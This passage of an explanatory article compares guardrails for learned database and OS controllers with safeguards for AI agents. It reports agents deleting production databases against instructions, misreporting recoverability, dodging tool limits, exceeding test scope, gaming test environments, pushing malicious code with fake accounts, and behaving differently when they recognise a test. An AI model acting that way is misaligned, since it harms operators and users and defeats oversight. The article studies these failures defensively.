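| Legal outputs | A memory allocation fits in the available memory |
| Good decisions | A cache policy finds data more often than one that discards items at random |
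| Low overhead | The model saves more time than it takes to run |
| Fairness and progress | No program that is ready to run waits too long for a processor |

The first three concern the model's inputs and outputs, so the system can check them before it carries out a decision. For example, it can refuse an allocation that exceeds the available memory before it affects any program. The other three depend on how the system performs afterwards, so a guardrail can detect a problem only once it has begun. The choice of comparison also matters, because a cache policy that beats random choice could still be worse than the heuristic it replaced.

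A guardrail can respond to a problem in four ways: report it, replace the learned policy with a fallback, retrain the model, or lower the priority of other tasks to free up resources. Only switching to the fallback and lowering other tasks' priority can help immediately, because a report leaves the policy running and retraining takes place separately, on newer data. Saxena and colleagues also warn that a hostile program could trigger retraining repeatedly.

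Saxena and colleagues demonstrate the framework on LinnOS, a learned policy for storage systems that keep copies of data on several disks. LinnOS predicts whether a disk will answer a request quickly. If it expects a slow response, the system withdraws the request and sends it to another disk that has a copy. The researchers call it a false submit when LinnOS predicts a fast response but the disk responds slowly.

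The guardrail checks the rate of false submits every second. If the rate exceeds 5%, the guardrail turns the model off and the kernel returns to its default policy. In the experiment, average response time after the guardrail took effect was lower than with LinnOS running without it. The paper plots this improvement but doesn't give a number for it. The experiment shows that the switch works but gives little evidence of how often such rules would miss a problem or act needlessly.

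The rule also doesn't limit how long an individual request can take. At 10,000 requests per second, it could allow almost 500 false submits each second, including some that take extremely long. Protecting each request would require another rule, such as sending a request to a second disk if the first hasn't answered within a few milliseconds.

Turning LinnOS off takes one line of code because its designers left the default policy in place. Switching policies is harder in other parts of Linux. *LDOS*, a SIGOPS article by researchers building an operating system around learned policies, says Linux has no unified way to replace one policy with another, and that doing so requires tedious code changes. It also warns that bad decisions deep in an operating system can be hard to detect, whereas a person can often recognize a chatbot's mistake.

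### SOL and Orca

SOL, an earlier framework for learned agents on cloud servers, also monitors inputs, outputs and performance, and takes corrective action. Developers write a function for each of these tasks. Saxena and colleagues object that this takes considerable work and ties each safeguard to one learned agent. An agent that controls memory and another that schedules programs may each pass their own checks but together slow down an application. Guardrails can instead check a measure of the whole system, such as whether every program gets a turn to run.

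Orca controls how fast a computer sends data over a network. A classical algorithm, Cubic, makes the rapid adjustments, and a learned model makes slower ones on top. Because Cubic is already running, Orca doesn't need to detect a failure before handing control to it. According to Saxena and colleagues, this design keeps much of Cubic's predictable behavior and reduces the time spent running the model. However, the model can still make a harmful adjustment, and the design relies on dividing the task into fast and slow decisions. An index manager couldn't easily do this, since an index either exists or doesn't.

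### Harm before reversal

If a change does harm at a constant rate, the total harm is

harm = rate of harm × (time to detect it + time to undo it)

The table compares two hypothetical cases. In the first, a storage policy sends 1,000 of its 10,000 requests per second to a slow disk, which adds 1 millisecond to each, and a guardrail turns the policy off after one second. In the second, a new index slows a query from 1 second to 100 seconds. The query runs ten times an hour, and the service takes the full 72 hours to drop the index. Undoing either change takes almost no time.

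| | Storage policy | New index |
|---|---|---|
| Time lost per hour of operation | 3,600 s | 990 s |
| Delay before reversal | 1 s | 72 hours |
| Tasks affected | 1,000 | 720 |
| Total time lost | 1 s | 71,280 s (19.8 hours) |
| Longest extra wait for one task | 0.001 s | 99 s |

The storage policy does harm more than three times as fast, but the index causes about 71,000 times as much in total because it stays in place much longer. Switching back therefore suits frequent decisions whose results appear quickly, and it also works better when each mistake is small. A shorter delay would reduce the number of 100-second queries, but even an ideal detector would have to wait for at least one to finish or run suspiciously long.

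Some detectors wait for a set number of runs instead of a length of time. If a query slows from 1 second to 100 and the detector needs three runs, the loss should be 3 × 99 = 297 seconds, whether the query runs every minute or every week. If the detector needs 15 runs, the loss should be 1,485 seconds.

This calculation underestimates the loss for queries that run often. If a new run starts every second and takes 100 seconds, the third run finishes after 102 seconds. By then about 100 runs have started, and the expected loss is roughly 10,000 seconds instead of 297. The real loss would probably be larger, because 100 slow queries running at once slow each other down. Restoring the old plan helps only later runs, unless the system cancels the ones in progress.

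### Switching before the harm occurs

In some systems, the switch back has to happen before the first failure. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for controlling physical systems. A complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better, while a simpler, thoroughly analyzed controller is ready to take over. A monitor tracks whether the simple controller could recover the system from its current state, and switches to that controller while it still can.

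Suppose a complex controller drives a car at 20 meters per second towards a wall, and the simple controller can only brake, at 5 meters per second squared. The car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop. But if the monitor checks only every half second, switching at 40 meters may be too late. If the car can accelerate by 2 meters per second squared, it could travel 10.25 meters before the next check and reach 21 meters per second, from which it needs 44.1 meters to stop. The monitor must therefore switch if the car is less than about 54.4 meters from the wall. With a longer delay between checks, the monitor must switch earlier and can use the complex controller less.

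Azure's loop has no such margin, because it acts only after measuring a regression. Applying Simplex fully to a database or an operating system would require a reliable model of which states are recoverable. Saxena and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with proving a learned policy safe. Proofs often need a model of the system, which is hard to build for an operating system and only approximates the system's behavior.

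Databases can still use simpler versions of the idea. A system could stop a query after 5 seconds and restart it under the old plan. If the old plan takes 1 second, the user waits 6 seconds instead of 100. This is safe for a query that only reads data, since restarting it changes nothing. Tian describes another version, in which SQL Server and Oracle can switch from a hash join to a nested loop mid-query, depending on how many rows they observe. The decision then relies less on the row estimates that cause many severe regressions.

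### Monthly reports and false alarms

Monitoring can't detect a regression in a query that doesn't run. If Azure monitors a new index for 72 hours, a query that runs once every 30 days has about a 10% chance of running in that time. In 2018, according to SQLPerformance, the service didn't review an index again after this period. Plan correction might detect the slower query later, but it would need at least three runs, which would take three months.

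AIM's detector keeps monitoring live performance, which is why Yadav and colleagues call it indispensable for work such as monthly reports. It can detect a slowdown when the report runs and remove the index before the next month. The first report is still slow, so an operator who knows about an important monthly job should test it separately before adding the index.

Dropping indexes carries a similar risk. When automatic dropping is on, Azure removes indexes that no query has used for 90 days, except on its Premium and Business Critical tiers. An index that serves only an annual report would look unused for most of the year. Microsoft says the service re-creates a dropped index if queries run more slowly without it, but the service can't measure that slowdown until the report runs. Rebuilding an index on a large table can also take much longer than dropping it, which adds to the delay.

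More sensitive monitoring catches more regressions but also causes more false alarms. Suppose a good index affects 20 queries, each with an independent 1% chance of appearing to regress because of noise. If one apparent regression triggers removal of the index, the chance of losing it is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Repeated checks raise the chance further unless the system requires stronger evidence at each one. An unnecessary reversal usually does less harm than leaving a severe regression in place, so some false alarms are acceptable, particularly when a query has become many times slower.

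### A baseline that has gone out of date

The loop compares performance before and after a change, but other things may have changed in between. If a table doubles in size during validation, a query that reads the whole table takes about twice as long under any plan, and the service may wrongly attribute the slowdown to a new index. Similarly, a drop in the amount of data can make a harmful change look good.

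Updating the baseline regularly avoids some of these mistakes but can hide a gradual decline. Suppose a detector compares each week with the previous one and reacts to slowdowns of 50% or more. A query that gets 10% slower every week never triggers it, yet after 20 weeks it takes about 6.7 times as long (1.1^20). An operator could keep both a recent baseline and an older one, and occasionally run the old controller on a few tasks to see how it performs under current conditions.

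The old decision may no longer be suitable. Microsoft warns that changes to indexes or statistics can make older plans invalid. It advises administrators not to force a plan permanently, because that prevents the optimizer from using a better one later. SQL Server's check after each reversal is therefore important, because it tests whether returning to the old plan helps.

### Repeated switching

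A system can also switch back and forth between the model and the heuristic. Suppose a guardrail turns the model off when its error rate is above 5% and on again when the rate is below 5%. If the rate fluctuates between 4% and 6%, the system keeps switching, and each switch may disrupt work in progress. Separate thresholds reduce this problem. For example, the guardrail could turn the model off above 5% and on again only after the rate has stayed below 2% for ten minutes.

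To apply that rule, the system has to know how the model would perform if it were turned back on. It could keep the model making predictions in the background and compare them with the actual response times, as in shadow evaluation. This works for LinnOS when the default policy sends a request to the disk that LinnOS made a prediction about. It works less well for a query optimizer, because the plans it doesn't use never run. The guardrail that Saxena and colleagues tested avoids this problem because it only turns LinnOS off, and someone has to decide when to try it again.

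Guardrails can interfere with each other even if each has sensible thresholds. Saxena and colleagues warn that correcting one violation may cause another, so the system alternates between the two. For example, one guardrail might reduce a program's memory to leave enough for other programs. The program then slows down, a second guardrail gives it more memory, and the first reduces it again. The researchers list this as an open problem.

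### Damage that reversal can't undo

Changes to indexes and query plans are unusually easy to reverse because they affect a query's speed but not its results. The database can rebuild a dropped index from the table, and the next query can use the old plan. But reversing a change can't recover the time users lost or complete a payment that failed because a query timed out.

A delay is more serious when it affects something outside the computer. SIGOPS describes a robot that navigated properly until it also had to run an object-recognition program. The operating system then missed the navigation controller's deadlines, and the controller failed catastrophically. The robot's developers could restore the earlier settings, but that would not undo an injury if the robot had already hit someone.

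A corrective action can itself cause permanent damage. One of the four guardrail responses lets the system kill a low-priority task when resources run short. Saxena and colleagues call this drastic and recommend it only when falling back to an existing policy isn't feasible. If the task had unsaved results, turning off the guardrail afterwards wouldn't recover them.

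## AI agents that operate computer systems

The learned controllers described so far choose from options that engineers have listed, such as 48 hint sets or the legal values of a memory setting. An AI agent can write new commands, combine them, and use any tool or password it can reach. So it can handle work that nobody has reduced to a list of options, such as finding out why a deployment failed, but its worst mistakes can do far more damage than a slow query.

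### Proposals, narrow interfaces and general access

Some agents only propose changes. *QUITE* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that rewrite slow SQL queries. In one example, a rewrite that does a repeated calculation only once makes a query 37.5 times faster. Unlike an optimizer hint, a rewrite can change the query's answer. Even the most powerful language models made errors of syntax or meaning in nearly 20% of rewrites, so QUITE checks that each new query is valid and equivalent to the original. This check matters because users are less likely to notice a wrong total than a slow report.

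The cloud provider Railway offers an agent that manages services, diagnoses failed deployments and submits code fixes for review, according to Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent can prepare a destructive operation, but a user must review it before it takes effect.

Other agents act without waiting for approval, but only through a narrow, fixed set of operations, such as changing a setting to a value within a given range. Railway gives outside agents predefined tools with short-lived credentials, and the user chooses which projects they can access.

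An agent with general access can run any command its user can. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), coding agents ran with the developer's full privileges by 2026. On a typical developer's machine, such an agent can read stored passwords, delete files and send requests to live systems. The operator decides how much access to give, so the same model can also run with narrower access.

### Tuning Linux through a narrow interface

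DAPLab's *LumOS* (2025) describes an agent that tunes the Linux scheduler on a running machine. The agent reads performance measurements and proposes new settings. Ordinary software then checks the units, the ranges and whether the settings are compatible with each other. If they pass, the system applies them provisionally, measures the result, and commits or reverts the change. The operator can require approval for changes, and the system keeps a log.

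*An Expert in Residence*, a paper from the project, reports that the agent did 5% better than Bayesian optimization when tuning one setting and 7.1% better when tuning two. It also beat a human expert by 2.98%. An optional second model makes quick changes while the main model is still working. While the system was recovering, the 95th-percentile response time was about 38 milliseconds with both models, 54 with the main model alone and 103 without tuning. Because the quick changes take effect before the main model has considered them, this approach relies on being able to reverse them. These figures don't measure how often the agent made a harmful change or how quickly it reverted one.

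*TuxBot* (Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence about safety. The system, which shares some of its developers with LumOS, tunes up to 41 Linux settings. A fast model adjusts them every few seconds, and a slower one revises the overall strategy. Both models request values for approved settings, and a separate program checks each request and carries it out, so neither model can write to the operating system directly. Across 13 workloads, TuxBot's final settings performed 72.5% better on average than the defaults, and a session cost about $0.20 in model fees.

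The researchers also gave an agent a terminal. While tuning a database, the agent switched off processors, changed how much unsaved data could build up in memory, and replaced the machine's performance profile. TuxBot's interface prevents such actions unless the operator has approved the settings involved.

The conventional tuners in the comparison used the same interface but still caused catastrophic slowdowns on two of the 13 workloads. In an example with the caching program Memcached, a tuner called MLOS combined settings that were each legal but made no sense together. The 99th-percentile response time rose from 1.4 to 68 milliseconds, while throughput fell by only 7%. Liargkovas and colleagues attribute TuxBot's better record to its language models, which can use the meaning of each setting to avoid such combinations.

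While tuning, TuxBot performed worse than the defaults in about 17% of five-second intervals, compared with 29% for MLOS. Those figures exclude the two workloads with catastrophic slowdowns. The comparison of final performance is somewhat biased toward TuxBot, because it stopped changing settings before the final measurements while MLOS kept experimenting.

Reverting a setting doesn't always restore performance. On the search program Xapian, the conventional tuners caused a queue of requests to build up, and the system didn't recover during the session. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive per second at a machine that can handle 1,100, and a bad setting halves its capacity for 20 seconds. By the time the tuner reverts the setting, 9,000 requests are waiting. The machine can clear only 100 of these per second while handling new arrivals, so it needs another 90 seconds to catch up. If users' programs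 give up waiting and resend their requests, arrivals may exceed 1,100 per second and the queue may never clear.

### Three deleted databases

The best-documented accidents involve agents with much broader access. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to the newsletter AI Eng Simplified. A "code and action freeze" was in effect, but only as an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the data. The user, Jason Lemkin, said the agent wrongly told him the data couldn't be restored, and that Replit's rollback feature then recovered it.

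The next case became public in March 2026. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the education site DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to move a website to another server. The agent had access to Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud servers and databases. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the agent mistakenly created duplicates, then deleted the production database while trying to remove them. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) adds that the backups were also deleted.

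Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, after Grigorev paid for faster support. He then set up backups in more places, daily restore tests, and protection against deletion. TechRepublic notes that none of these measures changed the agent itself. The measures would also protect the data against a careless person or a faulty script.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a similar accident weeks later. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to April 24, 2026, and identifies the agent as Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Techzine, the agent was working in a staging environment, separate from the live system, when it ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it without being asked.

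The agent found a Railway access token on the user's machine. Abdelwahab says this token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project. The agent used the token to send a request that deleted the storage volume holding the production database. Deleting the volume through Railway's website would have left 48 hours to undo it, but Railway's API had no such delay at the time.

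OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion caused a 30-hour outage. Early reports said the data and backups were lost, but Railway later recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware also reports that Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

Railway had already built safer tools for agents, but this agent bypassed them by using the token. A narrow interface therefore protects a system only if the agent has no other way to access it. An operator can give an agent a tool that only reads logs, but a password in a nearby file may still let the agent delete the database.

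These cases show that a single request can cause damage before monitoring can stop it. An alarm ten seconds after the PocketOS agent began deleting would have been too late. The cases can't be used to estimate how often agents cause such damage, because nobody has published the number of similar tasks that ended safely, and companies may keep other accidents private.

### Unintended actions in Anthropic's tests

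AI companies have also found unintended actions by searching their own records. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behavior by Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
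- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026) reports that the company then halted live internet access for its internal evaluations.

The link-shortening case is a small example of a general weakness in narrow interfaces, which accept only certain requests. An agent can sometimes combine allowed requests to get a result the restriction was meant to prevent, and checking each request separately won't catch this.

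Two other reports from Anthropic describe more serious events during cybersecurity tests, which ran without the safeguards of its released models. One, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet.

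Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately enabled internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. The task was to break into a simulated network, so this high rate is weak evidence of how often an agent would exceed its scope while maintaining a database.

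The search for the first four cases also shows that logs can reveal rare failures, but sometimes only months after the harm. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. This search missed a group of transcripts, one of which contained an incident from January 2026 that the company didn't find until August or later. A broader search then covered about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

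### ActPlane's rules inside the operating system

Many safeguards check an agent's commands before they run. An agent can get around a ban on a command by putting it in a script, because the command that runs the script looks harmless. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into the operating system's kernel. Programs go through the kernel to open files, start other programs and connect to the network, so the check also applies when a script does these things.

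ActPlane can enforce rules that depend on earlier events. For example, when a program reads a secret file, ActPlane labels that program and passes the label on to any program it starts and any file it writes. A rule can then stop any program with that label from connecting to the internet. Another rule might allow an agent to submit code only if the tests have passed since its last edit.

A rule can notify the agent, block an operation or kill the program responsible. The choice matters for irreversible operations because blocking prevents them, whereas killing the program happens after they occur. The agent can add stricter rules, but it can't weaken those that the operator loads before the agent starts.

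Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 recorded coding sessions based on 38 rules from real projects. The agent broke a rule in 114 sessions and followed it in 76. Some violations were direct, and others happened inside a script or a file that looked harmless. After the system responded, the agent could continue for up to five steps, and a violation counted as corrected only if the agent then complied.

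| System | Violations corrected, out of 114 | Compliant sessions wrongly disrupted, out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reviews each command | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern matching on commands | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks information between tools | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

The two versions of ActPlane detected about the same share of violations, 75% and 77%, but only the full version explains which rule the agent broke and how to comply. Agents complied after 98% of detections when they received an explanation and 31% when they did not. The explanations probably also account for some of the extra disruption, since an agent may obey a mistaken warning. The researchers traced 17 of the 18 disruptions to rules that were too broad.

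After the test, a language model revised the rules that had missed violations, and detection rose to 95%. But the model used evidence from the missed sessions, and the revised rules were then tested on those same sessions, so the result is better evidence that the rules can be repaired than that the new rules would catch unfamiliar violations.

A second test used 361 tasks that asked an agent to do something unsafe, such as leaking credentials or wiping system settings. Without ActPlane, the agent complied in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. With up to 100 rules, it slowed the researchers' workloads by 1.9–8.4%.

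This test may overstate how well ActPlane would prevent accidents. A language model wrote the rules for each task after reading the task's description, which often named the dangerous file or command. The PocketOS agent's assignment concerned a staging environment, so its description would probably not have mentioned deleting a production volume. To block the deletion, an operator would have needed to write a general rule in advance.

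ActPlane also can't monitor what happens inside another service. Some of the 28 missed cases involved uploads or changes to a database within a separate service. In the PocketOS case, ActPlane could have blocked all connections to Railway, or connections by any program that had read the token file. But it couldn't have blocked the deletion while allowing routine requests to Railway, because it detects the connection but not what the request does. Railway was better placed to do that, by limiting the token or delaying the deletion.

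### A guardrail with its own fallback policy

Blocking an action isn't always safe. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to carry out its next command may cause a crash. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes a guardrail called ReGuard, which is trained to predict danger and choose a safer action. The idea resembles the Simplex architecture, which switches to a simpler controller while recovery is still possible, but ReGuard learns both when to switch and what to do next.

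The operator first defines a margin, which measures how far the system is from failure. The value of a state is

value = max over policies of [smallest margin at any future time]

A negative value means no policy can avoid failure. Suppose an agent must keep at least $1,000 in an account that holds $1,500, and it is about to agree to three monthly payments of $200 that can't be canceled. With no other income, the margin would be $300 after the first payment, $100 after the second and −$100 after the third. A check that looks only one payment ahead would allow the agreement, but the agreement's value is −$100, so the guardrail should choose another action.

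ReGuard is a small language model that learns these values through trial and error in a simulator. It replaces the agent's action with its own whenever the predicted value is zero or lower. Pandya and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks.

In the driving test, ReGuard's fallback policy reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version that knew the car's exact position succeeded in 85.2% of runs, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning succeeded in 39.5%. When guarding other models, ReGuard raised their success rates more than a guardrail that only stopped the car. Pairing that guardrail with a separate recovery policy didn't help much, because the guardrail detected danger too late.

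In the shopping test, an agent had to bring the total of a full cart below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o, while the unguarded small models succeeded with four or five. With eight carts, a difference of two or three could easily be due to chance.

In the third test, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver. Its advice cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4%, but it had to intervene in 62.1% of steps. For a driver who listened only to urgent advice, failures fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so the test measured how well it could influence the driver, not whether it could work out the correct action.

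ReGuard's most worrying result came from the driving test, where it correctly recognized 99% of the actions from which its fallback could recover but only 56% of those from which it couldn't. It therefore allowed many actions that it should have replaced. Pandya and colleagues attribute this to an overestimate of the fallback's ability to recover.

The method also needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions lead to harm. An engineer can simulate a car among obstacles fairly easily, but a company's cloud account is harder to simulate because it depends on customers, other programs and outside services. The operator must also define failure in advance. A guardrail trained only to keep a database responding quickly might let an agent delete the database's backups.

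### Having AI write a rule instead

An operator can also use AI to design a fixed heuristic and keep the model out of live decisions. In 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write many versions of a program. An automatic evaluator scores each version, and the models build on the best. AlphaEvolve produced a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. Google reported that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources.

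The rule scores each machine by how well a job fits its remaining processors and memory. It addresses a common form of waste, where a machine has unused memory but can't take another job because it has no free processors. An engineer can read the rule, check what happens if a job requests almost no memory, and run it on past workloads before deployment. While jobs are running, the rule can only produce a score, so it can't find a password, misread an instruction or delete something.

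AI can also write safety rules. A language model translated 607 instructions from software projects into ActPlane rules, at about $0.03 each. People can inspect these rules before loading them, and the kernel then applies them without running the model.

A fixed rule can still cause severe regressions, as SQLite's planning heuristic did. When an AI searches for a program, the best of many candidates often scores well partly by luck, as in configuration tuning. The search may also choose a program that handles month-end workloads badly if the simulation used to evaluate candidates omits them. Reading the code helps only if it is short and the reader understands the system well enough to see what is missing.

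Human inspection may also disappear as operators automate more of the process. *Towards Agentic OS* (2025) presents SchedCP, which lets agents optimize Linux schedulers without human involvement. A separate component validates the agents' code before it runs. This keeps the model from acting directly on the machine, but the protection depends on what the automatic checks cover.

Fixed rules suit decisions that recur often and have a measurable result, such as placing jobs on machines. Liargkovas and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve and similar systems generally work offline or on narrow problems, whereas TuxBot responds to a running machine. A rule can also become outdated when workloads change, and someone must then rerun the search and the tests. Fixed rules help less with an unfamiliar outage, where an engineer may want an agent to read logs, form a theory and try a repair. The operator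 still has to decide which commands the agent can run and which of those need a person's approval.

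## Which safeguards carry over to AI agents

The safeguards for learned optimizers and tuners rely on conditions that databases usually meet, so engineers seldom have to state them. Using the same safeguards on AI agents assumes six things:

1. Fallback: a competent baseline can take over from the controller.
2. Correctness: every action open to the controller leaves the system correct, even if slow.
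3. Reversibility: someone can stop or undo a bad action.
4. Measurement: an action's effect appears soon, and engineers can tell what caused it.
5. Recurrence: the same kinds of situation come up again.
6. Consistency: the controller acts the same way in tests as in use.

Fallback, correctness and reversibility depend mostly on what the agent can access, so an operator can often restore them by restricting that access. Consistency depends on the model and is harder to restore.

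### A baseline that can take over

The old query optimizer can take over with almost no overhead, and it doesn't need a record of what the learned optimizer did earlier. Most operating-system policies are similar. Saxena and colleagues explain that these policies rely on so little history that they can often start making decisions immediately.

When an agent does an administrator's work, the baseline is usually a person. Suppose an agent spends 40 minutes on an outage, changes 15 settings and gets stuck. The engineer who takes over must first work out what the agent changed, and may take longer to fix the outage than if they had started alone. Engineers who rarely do the work also get worse at it. Even SCOPE's optimizer depends on people's skills. Zhang and colleagues report that up to 9% of each day's jobs carry hints that override its default behavior.

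An agent that suggests query rewrites can safely fall back to doing nothing, but one that is halfway through moving a database cannot. As in the Simplex architecture, a fallback has to take over while the system can still recover.

An operator can partly restore this premise by having the agent log each change with the command that undoes it, and by practicing handovers to see how long they take. This is an inference from ordinary engineering practice. In the closest test, by Pandya and colleagues, a trained fallback took over from other language models, but only in simulation.

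### Correct results from every permitted action

Hints don't change a query's answer. Marcus and colleagues assume that Bao has a list of valid hint sets in advance, so the list protects the answer however badly the model chooses.

A command line has no such list. The command that deletes a test volume may differ from the one that deletes a production volume only in an identifier, so a checker has to know what the identifier refers to.

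A narrow interface restores much of the premise, but engineers have to consider sequences of operations as well as single ones. An interface with 20 operations allows 8,000 sequences of three. Query hints mostly avoid this problem because each applies to a single query. Marcus and colleagues note that a plan does affect the next query, by changing which data are in memory, but that the effect tends to be short-lived. An agent's changes to settings, files and permissions, however, last until someone reverses them. TuxBot's tests support using a narrow interface for Linux settings, although legal values could still combine in harmful ways.

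### Stopping or undoing a bad action

A database can cancel a query that only reads data, and the next query can use the old plan. But an agent can delete data, send an email or publish a password. Backups help with deletion, but a shop that takes 500 orders an hour and backs up its database hourly could lose up to 500 orders when it restores a backup. Changing a published password prevents further use but doesn't recover what someone has already copied.

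An operator's options depend on where the effect occurs. In systems the operator controls, they can delay deletions for 48 hours and keep backups in an account the agent can't reach. For effects elsewhere, the operator can only hold the action back, for example by queuing emails for ten minutes or requiring approval for payments. Service providers helped recover the data after all three database deletions described earlier, but nobody can undo the leak of a customer list.

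### Measuring the effect and finding its cause

A database records how long each query took and which plan it used, but the effects of an agent's actions can take much longer to appear. If an agent turns off a backup job to free up disk space, the server may get faster, and people may not notice the problem until they need a backup.

Making many changes at once makes it harder to find the cause of a regression. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes in a day and errors rise that night. If a single change is responsible, engineers can find it in at most eight tests by undoing half of the remaining candidates each time, since 2^8 = 256 is more than 200. This fails if two changes cause the problem together, or if some changes can't be undone.

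An agent can also interfere with the measurement, which a query optimizer cannot do. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it sometimes exploited the test environment, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with that setup, and says the model's score depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating. An operator should therefore keep performance data and logs where the agent can't change them.

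Even specialists can take days to notice a problem. In July 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports 19 instances in 122 attempts between July 25 and 28. The security team detected unusual data transfers on July 28, according to the institute's *Incident Report*, so some activity may have gone unnoticed for up to three days.

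### Situations that recur

Most SCOPE jobs recur, so it is worthwhile to test them in advance. Some agent work also recurs, such as renewing certificates or clearing full disks. But operators want agents to handle outages nobody has seen before too, and past results are a poor guide to those.

The best evidence on recurrence for language models comes from chat. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested whether old conversations predict how a new model will behave. They cut off real ChatGPT conversations after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers then compared these rates with the rates after release.

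Forecasts from recent conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. Forecasts from a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.44, so even conversations about two years old were informative. But an agent's commands change its situation more than a chat reply usually does, and the claim that agents' work recurs as reliably as conversations do is only an inference.

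An operator can group an agent's tasks into types that recur and let the agent act alone only on types with a long record, much as HERO gives hints only for familiar plans. Someone still has to decide which tasks belong to the same type. A full disk on a web server may look like one on a database server but need a different repair.

### Acting the same in tests as in use

A learned query optimizer receives numbers that describe a plan but don't show whether a user is waiting, so it makes the same prediction from the same inputs in a test as in live use. But a language model reads instructions, file names and command output, any of which may reveal that it is being tested.

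Tests are usually easy for an AI agent to recognize. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9–100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions, but only 5.38% of the records from real use. In tests for misbehavior, GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how people were overseeing it in 62–76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use.

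UK AISI faced this problem when it studied the most serious case from its July tests, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the study, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The researchers used 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than that target.

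| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Models' awareness of being tested can raise or lower these rates. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more readily than it would in real use, which could make GPT-6 Astra look worse than it is. A model that suspects its own conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs, while Anthropic's newer models raised it much more often and attacked far less.

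Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real. Suppose a model recognizes 95% of tests and never attacks when it does, but would attack in 20% of real cases. Its measured attack rate would be 0.05 × 20% = 1%, the same as for a model that attacks in 1% of cases in both tests and real use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement.

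GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero might also rise where attacking is easier. When it held back, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, such as difficulty carrying out the attack, whereas Opus 5.5 mainly cited harm or the limits of its task.

Models can make the opposite mistake of treating real tasks as possibly simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic.

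### Building tests from real work

An operator can partly restore consistency by making tests resemble real use. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled about 5% of them as tests, almost the same share as it did in real use.

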